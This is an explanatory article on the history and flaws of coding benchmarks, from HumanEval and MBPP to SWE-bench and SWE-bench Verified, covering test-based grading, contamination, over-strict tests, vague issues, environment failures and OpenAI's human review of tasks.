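# Flaws, contamination and saturation in coding benchmarks: SWE-bench, SWE-bench Verified and what followed

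## From short programming puzzles to real bug reports (2021–2023)

SWE-bench is a benchmark, or fixed set of scored tasks, for AI systems that write software. Each task comes from a real bug report or feature request for an open-source project. The AI system receives the report and the project's code, and has to change the code to fix the bug or add the feature. SWE-bench then scores the change by running the project's own tests. Researchers at Princeton University and the University of Chicago released the benchmark in October 2023. OpenAI published a hand-checked subset, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of research on AI-written code, still describes that subset as the most cited measure of coding ability on whole projects.

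Grading by tests accounts for much of SWE-bench's appeal and a good part of its later trouble. Its designers adopted the method from smaller benchmarks, two of which date from 2021.

### Grading code by running it

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, and HumanEval, a set of problems for measuring it. At the time, researchers mostly scored generated code by how closely its text matched a reference solution, often with BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences. But two programs can look different and do exactly the same thing, and Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs from Codex often had higher BLEU scores than right ones. So they judged programs by running them, as working programmers do when deciding whether to accept new code.

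A HumanEval problem consists of the first line of a Python function and a short description of what the function should do. In `incr_list`, one of the easy ones, the function should return a list with every element increased by one, and the description includes the example that `[1, 2, 3]` should become `[2, 3, 4]`. The model writes the rest of the function. The grading program calls the function on several inputs, compares each output with the expected one, and counts the problem as solved only if every test passes. HumanEval has 164 problems, with an average of 7.7 tests each.

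Models generate text with some randomness, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. The usual measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues drew n attempts per problem (200 in their case), counted the number c that passed, and averaged this quantity over all the problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

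Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts fail. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, the share of attempts that pass. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. GPT-3, an earlier general-purpose model, solved none.

A month later, a group at Google published a similar set, Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021). The group paid crowdworkers who knew basic Python to write 974 short problems, each with a solution and three tests. The model saw the tests along with the problem. Google's largest model, given 80 attempts at each problem and no extra training on the task, wrote a passing program for 59.6% of them.

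The crowdworkers' problems varied in quality. One asked for a function to count the squares in a rectangle, without saying what sort of squares. Others had tests that expected odd results, such as a decimal number cut down to a whole one. Austin and colleagues went through part of the set by hand and rewrote or dropped the bad problems, leaving 426 that they trusted. On 100 problems that appear in both the original and the edited version, the same model's score rose from 63% to 79%, though some of that gain may come from the edits making problems easier as well as clearer.

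### How HumanEval and MBPP wore out

Both sets are now outdated as measures of the best models. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, already solved 88.4% of HumanEval. Rodriguez-Cardenas, Li and colleagues (2026) reported in *Towards Comprehensive Benchmarking Infrastructure for LLMs In Software Engineering* that the top models scored above 90%, and judged the set useless for telling them apart. A benchmark is called saturated when leading models score too close to its maximum for it to distinguish between them.

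High scores were also less reliable than they looked. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, suspected that a handful of simple tests per problem let wrong programs pass, and built a tool, EvalPlus, to check. They had ChatGPT write about 30 tricky inputs for each HumanEval problem. A program then made about a thousand more by altering those inputs slightly, such as adding one to a number or dropping an item from a list. For every input, they compared the output of the model's code with that of a reference solution. By their count, the average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6 to 764.1.

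GPT-4 fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT from 73.2% to 63.4%. There are 164 problems, so about 20 of the 145 GPT-4 programs that had passed were wrong. Problem 58, for example, asks for the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order and without duplicates. ChatGPT wrote a function that sorted them correctly but then converted the list into a set, a Python structure that does not keep order. The function had passed because its output happened to be correct on the few original inputs.

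The larger test set also changed the ranking of models. Two openly available models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests but beat it on the larger set. Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of the reference solutions, 11% of the total, including a date checker that rejected 31 December 1999 because its author had left out a pair of brackets. They noted too that some problem descriptions were vague, so a capable model could interpret them in a way the tests do not accept.

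Adding tests does not prevent contamination, which occurs when a model is exposed during training to the tasks or answers later used to test it. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval's problems by hand to avoid this, because Codex was trained on code from GitHub, which already held solutions to many published exercises. GitHub is the website where most open-source projects keep their code.

In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) searched two open collections of training data, the Pile and the Stack, for code resembling each benchmark's reference solutions. Their similarity score, out of 100, combined a measure of matching text with a measure of matching program structure. The structural measure came from a plagiarism detector for student work that ignores variable names. Depending on the collection and the benchmark,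 3.6% to 20.8% of the solutions had a match that scored 100.

Riddell and colleagues found that StarCoderBase, an open model trained on the Stack, solved 72% of the tenth of MBPP problems whose solutions most resembled its training data, and 22% of the tenth that least resembled it. To check whether problems with close matches were just easier, they took the 104 MBPP problems with a perfect match in the Stack and gave them to CodeGen-NL, a model trained on the Pile, which lacked nearly all of those matches. CodeGen-NL solved 11.5% of them, against 19.6% of MBPP as a whole, so these problems were if anything harder than average. StarCoderBase still solved 71.2% of them.

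However, the 12.2% of HumanEval solutions found in the Pile cannot be copies of the benchmark, because the Pile dates from 2020 and HumanEval from 2021. They are short, common programs that somebody had already written. The count could also be too high or too low, because the structural measure sometimes matched programs that did different things, and a search for a single reference solution misses other correct solutions in the data. The gap in scores is too large for these problems to explain it entirely, but part of it reflects familiarity with ordinary code rather than exposure to the benchmark.

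### How SWE-bench turned bug fixes into tasks

A more basic limit of HumanEval and MBPP was that their problems take only a few lines to solve. Most programming work happens inside large existing projects, where finding the code to change can be harder than changing it. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) saw that GitHub already held a record of such work in a form that a computer could grade.

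An issue is a public note that reports a bug or asks for a feature. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to the code, which the project's maintainers discuss and, if they approve, merge into the project. When a merged pull request fixes an issue and adds tests for the fix, the two together supply everything a benchmark task needs: a problem, a starting point (the code just before the change), a correct answer and a way to check solutions. A patch is a set of changes to a program's code, and the one the project adopted, which serves as the correct answer, is called the gold patch.

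Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 of the most downloaded Python packages, including Django (a framework for websites), matplotlib (charts) and scikit-learn (machine learning). They kept the 11,407 that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's test files.

The researchers then filtered the candidates by running the code. For each one, they installed the project as it stood before the change, added the new tests and ran them, then applied the gold patch and ran them again. They discarded a candidate if anything failed to install or run, or if no test went from failing to passing. They also discarded tasks whose tests, before the gold patch, failed with errors typical of a missing name. Such tests probably call a function that the gold patch introduces, and nobody could guess its name from the issue. This left 2,294 tasks,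 spread very unevenly across projects. Django accounts for 850 of them and Flask, a smaller web framework, for 11.

No one reviewed the tasks individually to see whether they were fair. Jimenez and colleagues recruited no human task workers at any stage. They presented the small amount of manual labour as an advantage because it would let them keep adding tasks created after a model's training date.

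The model receives the text of the issue, 195 words on average, and the code, on average 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files. It does not receive the gold patch, the tests, or the discussion in the pull request, where maintainers often settle what the fix should look like. It must return a patch, which the grading program applies before running two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the gold patch and passed after it, so they check whether the issue is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after, so they check that nothing else broke. The typical task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, the latter only from test files that the pull request touched. A task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes.

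The first scores were tiny.

| Model | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 1.96% |
| GPT-4-turbo (OpenAI) | 1.31% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 0.17% |

The set-up partly explains these low scores. No model of the time could take in a whole project, so a simple keyword search chose which files to show it. At one common setting, the search missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks. The model then had to write its patch in one go, without running anything. More than half of Claude 2's patches were so badly formed that the grading program could not apply them. Even when Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 exactly the files that the gold patch had edited, it solved only 4.8% of tasks. They also compared tasks from before and after 2023, found little difference for most models, and took this as a sign that the models were not simply recalling later versions of the code.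 However, the models solved so few tasks from either period that the comparison could not have revealed much.

### Two grading errors and the score

HumanEval's tests were written to grade unseen programs, whereas SWE-bench reuses tests that contributors to projects such as Django wrote to confirm one particular fix and to alert future maintainers if someone undoes it. Such a test can require the exact wording of an error message, because the contributor's fix produces that wording, and it can miss a partial fix that the contributor never considered. Neither is a problem for the test's original purpose, but when the test is used to grade someone else's fix, it can reject a correct one or accept an incomplete one.

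A false rejection is a correct fix that the tests mark as wrong. A false acceptance is a wrong or incomplete fix that the tests mark as right. Let p be the share of tasks that a model truly solves, r the share of its correct fixes that the tests reject, and a the share of its wrong answers that they accept. Then

observed score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

The first term counts correct fixes that pass the tests, and the second counts wrong ones that pass. Suppose a model correctly solves half of the tasks, the tests reject 30% of its correct fixes, and they accept 5% of its wrong ones. The observed score is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.375, or 37.5%. False rejections lower the score by 15 percentage points, and false acceptances raise it by 2.5.

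The two errors shift the score in opposite directions, so they can cancel and leave a score that is about right even when many of the individual verdicts are wrong. With the rates in the example, they cancel exactly when p is one in seven. The score is too high for models weaker than that and too low for stronger ones, and a perfect model would score 70%. The errors also shrink differences between models by a factor of 1 − r − a, so a true lead of 20 points shows up as 13.

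The earlier benchmarks show roughly how large these rates can be. If the enlarged tests of Liu and colleagues are correct, GPT-4 failed 39 HumanEval problems and the original tests wrongly accepted 20 of those solutions, so a was about one half. If the hand-edited MBPP problems of Austin and colleagues correctly show what the model could solve, it failed the original versions of 16 of those 79 problems, so r was about one fifth. Neither figure carries over to SWE-bench, because both rates depend on the model as well as the tests. Claude 2's a on SWE-bench cannot have been much above 2%, since its entire score was 1.96%, and a patch that the grading program cannot apply is never wrongly accepted.

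At scores that low, false rejections were hard to notice. If the tests had rejected 30% of Claude 2's correct fixes and accepted no wrong ones, its true success rate would have been 2.8%, less than one point above its score of 1.96%. The same rejection rate would take 15 points from a model that solves half of the tasks. By August 2024, the best systems had reached 20% on SWE-bench. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) listed three faults in the benchmark, all of a kind that lowers scores.

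## Why correct fixes were marked wrong (2023–2024)

OpenAI used SWE-bench to judge how well its models could act on their own, which it tracked as a possible danger, so it worried about scores that understated their ability. It found that many tests were too specific, that many issues were too vague to show what a fix should do, and that the software needed to run the tests did not always install properly. OpenAI credited Tao Lin with first pointing out many of these problems, but didn't say when or how he did so. A group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign published its own count of some of the same problems in July 2024, a month before OpenAI.

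### Tests that accept only one fix

OpenAI's main example is scikit-learn task 14520, which concerns `TfidfVectorizer`, a tool that turns documents into lists of word weights. One of its methods has a `copy` option that should control whether the method works on a copy of the data or overwrites the original. A user noticed that the method ignored the option and always behaved as if it were set to `False`. The user linked to the two relevant lines of code and ended by asking, "Is there anything I am missing?" The model receives only this post and the code.

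A programmer could respond to this by making the option work, deleting it, or keeping it and warning people that it does nothing. The maintainers chose the warning. The task's test therefore calls the method with `copy=True` and passes only if the program issues a deprecation warning, a notice that a feature will be removed in a later release. The warning must also match the maintainers' text, which begins "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22" and then gives 0.24 as the version in which it will be removed.

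A model that makes the option work fails this test because its code has nothing to warn about. A model that adds a warning, as the maintainers did, but words it "The copy option has no effect" also fails, because the wording differs from theirs. The maintainers settled on their wording in a pull request discussion that the model isn't given. OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible, and the most likely way for a model to pass is to have been trained on scikit-learn's later code.

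A test like this is called over-strict, or narrow, because it requires a detail that the problem statement doesn't mention. Jimenez and colleagues' filter for missing-name errors catches tests that call a function that doesn't exist yet. But the test for 14520 calls an existing method and fails on the old code only because no warning appears. A test for an ordinary bug fails in much the same way, so the two are hard to distinguish automatically.

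OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, a guide for the developers it later hired to review the tasks, lists the details that usually make tests too narrow. These are functions, variable names and error messages that the gold patch introduces but the issue omits or gives differently. The guide also warns about wide tests, which check behaviour that the problem statement does not request. This can happen when one pull request fixes several things and adds tests for all of them. Both faults remained after the review, and in 2026 OpenAI cited pylint 4551 as a narrow case and sympy 18199 as a wide one.

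Still, some fixes that seem to work are rightly marked wrong. Anthropic reviewed failed attempts by an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified and found that some patched a symptom when the code needed a deeper change. Others solved the problem but did not match the tests, and Anthropic considered those failures a little unfair. In both cases the model often treated the task as solved, because it could not see the tests.

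### Issues with several sensible readings

Correct fixes fail when the tests require something the issue doesn't spell out. In principle, then, someone could repair 14520 either by adding the warning's text to the issue or by loosening the test.

Under OpenAI's guide, reviewers rate the issue and the tests separately, each from 0 (no problem) to 3 (severe). To rate the issue, they imagine an experienced engineer who has its text and the whole codebase but cannot ask anyone for clarification. They are not supposed to read the discussion below the issue on GitHub or follow any links, because the model gets only the main text of the issue. The person who reported 14520 was asking the maintainers a question, but a model has to answer it alone, starting with whether the behaviour is a bug.

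OpenAI gives example tasks for each rating:

| Task | What the guide rates | Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| sympy 18030 | Issue | 1 | Some gaps, but one sensible interpretation |
| scikit-learn 14520 | Issue | 2 | Vague, with an unclear goal |
| pylint 5743 | Issue | 3 | Almost impossible to understand without more information |
| sympy 17022 | Tests | 2 | May miss some perfectly reasonable solutions |
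| scikit-learn 14520 | Tests | 3 | Too narrow or too broad, or aimed at something else |

*Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes vague issues that outline two possible solutions without indicating which one the maintainers wanted. A model that implements the other solution fails the tests, even though the issue suggested it.

### The hand count in SWE-bench Lite

Xia and colleagues, the Illinois group, built Agentless, a system for fixing bugs. It has a language model find the code to change and then write several candidate patches, without letting the model choose its own steps. They tested it on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks from the full benchmark, and then read every issue alongside its gold patch to classify the problems.

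The SWE-bench team had made Lite to let researchers test their systems faster and more cheaply. According to SWE-bench, the team dropped issues with fewer than 40 words, issues that contained images or outside links, and issues that referred to other issues or to particular versions of the code. It also dropped tasks whose gold patch edited more than one file or made more than three separate edits, and tasks whose tests checked error messages. It then drew 300 of the remaining tasks at random. Several of these rules would have excluded scikit-learn 14520, whose text is only 36 words long, including two links to a particular version of the code.

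So Lite had already been through a filter that should have removed many of the worst cases. Xia and colleagues still found these:

| What the issue contains | Share of the 300 tasks |
|---|---|
| Too little information to solve the task | 9.3% |
| A suggested solution that differs from the gold patch | 4.3% |
| The exact gold patch | 4.3% |
| Every step of the solution, described in words | 10.0% |

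Some of the tasks with too little information have tests that require a specific function name or error message wording that the issue does not give. Xia and colleagues pointed out that Lite's filter was supposed to have removed such tasks. A user had already asked about that filter on the project's GitHub page in May 2024.

The flaws in the first two rows of the table make a model look worse than it is, while those in the last two make it look better. Xia and colleagues removed the 48 tasks in the first three rows, but kept those that only described the solution in words, and recalculated the scores of 20 systems and configurations on the remaining 252. The ranking barely changed. Agentless rose from 27.3% to 28.2%, while SWE-agent, an earlier system running on GPT-4, fell from 18.0% to 16.7%.

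These small shifts do not mean that the faults were harmless, because removing very easy and nearly impossible tasks together leaves the average about the same. By subtraction, Agentless had solved 11 of the 48 removed tasks and SWE-agent 12, roughly a quarter each, although many of the 48 were supposedly unsolvable. Much of this is probably because 13 of them had the answer printed in the issue.

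The percentages also depend on judgement. In a later revision of their paper, Xia and colleagues judged that 10.0% of tasks gave too little information and 5.0% contained misleading suggestions, which left 249 tasks. The rates in Lite are probably lower than those in the full benchmark because of Lite's filter. OpenAI's reviewers, who used a stricter rule, later flagged 38.3% of the issues in a sample of 1,699 tasks from the full set as too vague. Xia and colleagues would have preferred to add the missing information to the faulty issues, but they left those tasks out because they could not rerun the commercial systems on changed tasks.

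### Environments in which every fix fails

A test can also fail because of the environment it runs in (the operating system, Python version and installed packages). Each SWE-bench task uses an old snapshot of a project's code, which depends on other packages as they were at that time. If the installation instructions don't specify a package's version, the installer usually fetches a recent one. That version may no longer include a function the old code calls, so every test that reaches the call crashes, whatever the model wrote.

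Because every test has to pass, a single crash of this kind can cause a correct fix to be marked wrong. Differences between operating systems can do the same. For instance, an old package may need compiling during installation, which can work on one system and fail on another. Other tests contact a website, and they fail if the site no longer exists or the computer has no internet access. People who run benchmarks often block internet access so that models can't look up the answers.

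Jimenez and colleagues had checked the gold patches only on their own machines, and other people often had trouble setting up the same tasks. In April and May 2024, SWE-bench users reported on GitHub that old versions of Python would not install and that some pass-to-pass tests failed on the unmodified program. One user found that the grading program did not count Django gold patches as solving their tasks even when its log showed that all tests had passed. Xia and colleagues avoided the official grading script because of its problems and used another developer's version.

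The SWE-bench team had relied on conda, a tool that gives each project its own set of packages. It admitted in SWE-bench's *Containerized Evaluation Harness* (2024) that this had left too much unspecified. In April 2024 the team specified an exact version of each package. Results still varied with users' operating systems and settings, so on June 27 the team released a new grading program, built with OpenAI's help, that runs every task in Docker.

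Docker packs a program together with its operating-system files, language version and packages into an image, a stored copy that other computers can run. The new grading program builds these images in three layers. The bottom layer holds what all tasks need. The middle layer has about 60 environment images, each shared by a group of tasks. The top layer has one image per task, with that task's code and remaining packages. Keeping every image takes about 2,000 gigabytes, so by default the program deletes the top layer after use and rebuilds it for the next run.

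With this set-up, the gold patch (the official solution) passed consistently on 2,289 of the 2,294 tasks, and on all 300 in Lite, so no fix could be relied on to pass the other five tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI models, later published ready-made images for 2,290 tasks, which let evaluators download a working environment instead of building one. It also shrank the collection to 67 gibibytes (about 72 gigabytes).

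### Tasks left out of later scores

Docker made the results much more consistent, but companies still could not get every task to run on their own systems. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the gold patch passed on only 489 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) lists the 11 tasks that failed, five of them from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. Another of the 11, scikit-learn 14710, was also excluded from a comparison by Harbor, a framework for running such tests, because the task's results on one cloud service were repeatedly anomalous.

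Anthropic handled the 11 tasks differently in its two main scores. The first score allowed one attempt per task and counted the 11 as failures, to match the official leaderboard, which gave about 62.3%. The second used more compute to make several attempts at each task and pick the most promising one. It left out the 11 tasks and came to 70.3%. On the same 489 tasks, single attempts scored 63.7%, so 1.4 points of the 8-point gap between the two main scores came from the difference in counting.

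OpenAI left out more tasks, running o3 and o4-mini on 477 of the 500. Epoch AI attributed the omission to infrastructure problems. OpenAI also used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and its *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* reports a score of 74.9%. On the full set, GPT-5 would have scored about 71% if it had failed all 23 missing tasks and about 76% if it had solved them all.

The true effect is probably much smaller than that range suggests. Epoch AI excluded 16 of the 500 tasks from its own runs because of problems such as incompatible packages and tests that needed the internet. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* removes the same 16 from the published results of a GPT-5 Mini run done elsewhere on all 500 tasks, which changes the score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

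This check covers one model, and the result could differ for others. The exclusions could add at most 3.2 points to a model's score, if it solved all 484 remaining tasks and none of the 16. That is unlikely, because at least one run on a public leaderboard had solved 11 of the 16. Those tasks can evidently be solved in a working environment, and the fault lay in the set-up. For later releases, Anthropic fixed the problems and used all 500 tasks.

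### When the hardware changes the score

Even when every task runs, the hardware can affect the result. Models now work on these tasks as agents, running commands, installing packages and testing their changes before submitting a patch. An agent that runs out of memory partway through may never finish a fix that would have been correct.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in 2026, measured this effect. Most of the work used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which agents complete tasks by typing commands. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system had treated this amount as a strict limit and shut down any task that exceeded it, even briefly. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of system errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

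Anthropic then ran the benchmark at six settings, from the strict limit to no limit, using the same Claude model, scaffold (the software that lets the model use tools) and tasks each time.

| Resource limit | Tasks that failed through system errors |
|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% |
| No limit | 0.5% |

The model's score was 6 percentage points higher with no memory limit than with the strict one. Only part of that gain can come from preventing crashes in runs that would have succeeded. Between the strict limit and three times the recommended amount, system errors fell by more than half but the score hardly moved, because most of the agents that crashed were not on track to reach a correct answer anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. The extra memory effectively made the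 test easier by letting agents use heavier methods, such as installing a large set of data-analysis packages for a statistics problem that had a leaner solution.

The effect on SWE-bench was smaller, as one would expect, since its tasks need fewer resources than those in Terminal-Bench. Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each with different amounts of memory, and five times the usual amount raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic reports no significance test for this increase, and the experiment does not show how much of it came from correct fixes that would otherwise have been marked wrong.

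Still, 1.54 points is enough to swap two models that are close together on a leaderboard. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of differences below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups. Besides memory, time limits affect scores in some configurations. Anthropic's staff also noticed that scores changed with the time of day, possibly because the model responded more slowly when many people were using it, but they did not measure the effect.

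The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since repaired tasks with faults much like those in SWE-bench. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) reported changes to 28 tasks, and models then solved several that none had solved before. The largest gains came on tasks where the software had changed over time, the resource limits had been wrong or the instructions had not matched what the task required.

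## Ninety-three developers check the tasks: SWE-bench Verified (August 2024)

The new grading program repaired the environments, but over-strict tests and vague issues remained, and people had to read the tasks to find them. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the 2,294 in SWE-bench. In August 2024 it released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 of the tasks that passed the review, along with the developers' ratings. OpenAI intended it to replace both the full benchmark and SWE-bench Lite.

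### Why a low score worried OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) describes how the company planned to watch its models for abilities that could lead to a catastrophe, such as many deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One of the four risks it tracked was model autonomy. A model that can work without supervision might be able to copy itself to other computers, acquire money or computing power, or improve itself.

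OpenAI rates each risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical. A model can reach Medium on autonomy by completing well-specified coding tasks in a small or purpose-built codebase with only basic supporting software. To reach High, it would have to do open-ended machine-learning work on a production codebase, of a kind that brings self-improvement significantly closer. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could release a model only if its ratings were Medium or lower after safeguards.

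OpenAI used SWE-bench as evidence about the Medium level. Underestimating a model on this benchmark alone would not have led to the release of a forbidden model, because the rules allowed the release of both Low and Medium models, but it could have delayed the first warning. The faults also mattered because the definition of Medium refers to well-specified tasks. A model that fails scikit-learn 14520 because it can't guess the wording of a warning has not failed a well-specified task, so its failure is weak evidence about which level it belongs to.

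Like faulty tasks, a weak scaffold (the software around a model) can lead testers to underestimate the model. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold, which searched for relevant files and passed them to the model, to 28.3% with a later one called CodeR. Developers outside OpenAI had thus raised the score tenfold by changing the scaffold. Such improvements can make a risk rating given at release out of date, so OpenAI's framework calls for repeated testing, including during and after training.

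### How the developers rated each task

Before the review, OpenAI's engineers labelled 50 tasks and used them as an entry test. Every developer had to pass it and received detailed feedback during training. The developers all had experience with Python but not necessarily with the 12 projects, so OpenAI gave them time to get to know each codebase. Three developers reviewed each task separately, for a total of 5,097 reviews, or about 55 per person.

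In each review, the developer rated the clarity of the issue and the fairness of the fail-to-pass tests on the 0–3 scales described earlier. On OpenAI's scale for tests, a 0 means every possible solution would pass, and a 1 means some unusual ones might fail. Developers had to justify each rating in at least 100 characters and say how confident they were in their answers. They could also report any other major fault, but the form had no specific question about whether the tests would accept a wrong fix.

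The reviewers may have been lenient about vague issues because OpenAI asked them to familiarise themselves with the pull request before rating the issue. Someone who already knows the solution can easily find a description clearer than it is. But knowing the solution also helps a reviewer notice when the tests require something the issue leaves out.

One of OpenAI's examples of a good task comes from SymPy, a Python package for algebra. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed when given the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and included the code that caused the crash. The new test calls `kernS` on the same expression and checks that the result is correct. Unlike the test for scikit-learn 14520, it doesn't depend on any choice the maintainers made later. The reviewer whose comments OpenAI published gave both the issue and the test a 0.

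Reviewers also estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer who had already spent a few hours with the codebase. Combining the time bands in OpenAI's guide with the counts it published for Verified gives this breakdown:

| Estimated time | Example from the guide | Tasks in Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | Adding some assertions to a function | 196 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | A small change that needs some thought | 259 |
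| Over 1 hour | Rewriting much of a function, or editing several files | 45 |

Reviewers guessed these times from reading, and nobody timed an engineer. If an issue was too vague to solve, reviewers could assume that someone had clarified what the fix should do. The labels are therefore meant to measure how hard the programming is, separately from how hard it is to work out what the maintainers wanted.

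To combine the three reviews, OpenAI took the most severe rating on each scale. It removed a task if either combined rating was 2 or 3, or if a reviewer had reported another major fault. From the remaining tasks, it kept as many as possible of those estimated to take over an hour, then chose others at random to reach 500.

### Two-thirds of the tasks removed

OpenAI's reviewers objected to most of the tasks:

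| Result | Share of the 1,699 tasks |
|---|---|
| At least one reviewer found the issue too vague | 38.3% |
| At least one reviewer thought the tests might reject correct fixes | 61.1% |
| Removed for any reason | 68.3% |

The first two rows add up to 99.4%, yet OpenAI removed only 68.3% of the tasks, so at least 31.1% must have had both flags. At least four in five of the tasks with vague issues therefore also had suspect tests. This overlap makes sense, because when an issue doesn't say what a fix should do, almost any precise test will require something unstated. Suspect tests alone would have removed 61.1% of the tasks, and vague issues and other faults added only 7.2 percentage points.

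About 539 tasks passed the review, so the final 500 include nearly all of them. The pass rate varied with difficulty. Reviewers expected 22.2% of the full sample, or about 377 tasks, to take an hour or more. If OpenAI kept every one of these that passed, as its selection rule implies, only 45 passed, or 12%. Of the roughly 1,322 shorter tasks, about 494 passed, or 37%.

A long fix involves more design choices than a short one, so its tests are more likely to depend on something the issue doesn't mention. Reviewers may also have been quicker to doubt tests for a fix they found complicated. After the filtering, 91% of the remaining tasks were estimated to take less than an hour.

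### What one objection out of three does to the numbers

Because the most severe rating counted, one reviewer could remove a task. The 61.1% is therefore the share of tasks whose tests at least one of three reviewers seriously doubted, not the share whose tests were unfair.

A simple calculation illustrates how much this matters. Suppose that each reviewer flags any given task with the same probability q, independently of the other two. The chance that at least one of them flags it is

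1 − (1 − q)³

which equals 61.1% when q is about 27%. Under a majority rule, with at least two of the three reviewers having to flag the task, the chance would be

3q²(1 − q) + q³

or about 18%. The same calculation for vague issues gives smaller figures:

| Objection | Any of three reviewers (OpenAI's rule) | One reviewer (illustration) | At least two of three (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague issue | 38.3% | 15% | 6% |
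| Unfair tests | 61.1% | 27% | 18% |

Real reviewers are not independent in this sense, because more than one of them will notice an obviously unfair test. The more they agree, the higher the figures in the last two columns. If all three had always agreed, every column would show the same number. The majority figure for unfair tests could therefore be anywhere from about 18% to 61.1%.

OpenAI acknowledged that its rule probably removed too many tasks, but accepted this to have more confidence in those it kept. This was reasonable because it had more than three times as many tasks as it wanted. Suppose a reviewer notices an unfair test 70% of the time. One reviewer would let 30% of them through, and a majority vote among three would let through about 22%. OpenAI's rule would let through only 2.7%, because all three reviewers would have to miss the fault.

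That last figure again depends on reviewers missing faults independently. Some faults are hard to see without knowing the project well, so all three reviewers can overlook the same one. The narrow test in pylint 4551 passed review despite the strict rule.

### GPT-4o's score doubles

OpenAI tested GPT-4o, its main model at the time, on the original SWE-bench and on Verified, using several openly available scaffolds. GPT-4o did best with Agentless, built by Xia and colleagues, solving 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of Verified. OpenAI took the increase as support for its suspicion that the original benchmark underestimated models' abilities.

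The difference is too large to be explained by the random choice of tasks, because a score of 33.2% on 500 tasks has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way. However, easier tasks can also double a score, and Verified contains fewer long tasks than the original.

The shift away from long tasks accounts for at most 2.7 of the 17.2 points gained. Its effect would be largest if GPT-4o solved none of the tasks estimated to take an hour or more. To score 16% overall, it would then have solved 20.6% of the shorter tasks, which make up 77.8% of the original benchmark. At the same success rate, it would score 18.7% on a benchmark where 91% of the tasks are estimated to take under an hour. A shift within these shorter tasks, from those of 15 minutes to an hour towards those of under 15 minutes, could account for more.

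OpenAI checked for both effects by comparing scores within each difficulty band, averaged over all the scaffolds. If Verified merely had a larger share of easy tasks, scores within each band would not rise. SWE-bench Lite seemed to fit this pattern, with higher scores than the original SWE-bench overall but similar scores within each band. On Verified, scores rose within the bands too, as expected if the review had removed impossible tasks at every difficulty level.

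The rise was clearest in the two bands below one hour, which contain most of the tasks. The evidence for longer tasks is much weaker because Verified has only 45 of them. A scaffold with a true success rate of 10% on such tasks would solve four or five of the 45 on average, but could solve one or nine by chance. OpenAI also ran each scaffold only once, using default settings or the closest documented ones it could find, so some of its results may differ from those on the official leaderboard.

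The removed tasks may have been harder than the others in their time bands, and more runs would not settle whether they were. A 20-minute task and a 55-minute task are in the same band. If reviewers objected more often to the harder tasks within a band, removing those tasks would raise the band's score even if their tests were fair. This is plausible because reviewers objected to a far larger share of the long tasks than of the short ones.

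### How GPT-4o did on the removed tasks

The two scores also allow a rough estimate of how GPT-4o performed on the tasks that OpenAI threw out. The original score is an average over the 31.7% of tasks that survived and the 68.3% that did not. If x is the score on the removed tasks, then

0.317 × 33.2% + 0.683 × x = 16%

and x is about 8%. This treats the 1,699 reviewed tasks as typical of the whole benchmark and the final 500 as typical of the survivors, both of which should be close enough for a rough figure.

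GPT-4o therefore passed the removed tasks about a quarter as often as the ones OpenAI kept. Many of the removed tasks must have been hard or unfair, but they were not all impossible, or GPT-4o could have scored no more than 10.5% on the original benchmark. In the sample of 1,699, a pass rate of 8% would mean about 93 passes among the 1,160 removed tasks. Some of these passes may have been wrong fixes that the tests accepted, or solutions the model remembered from training.

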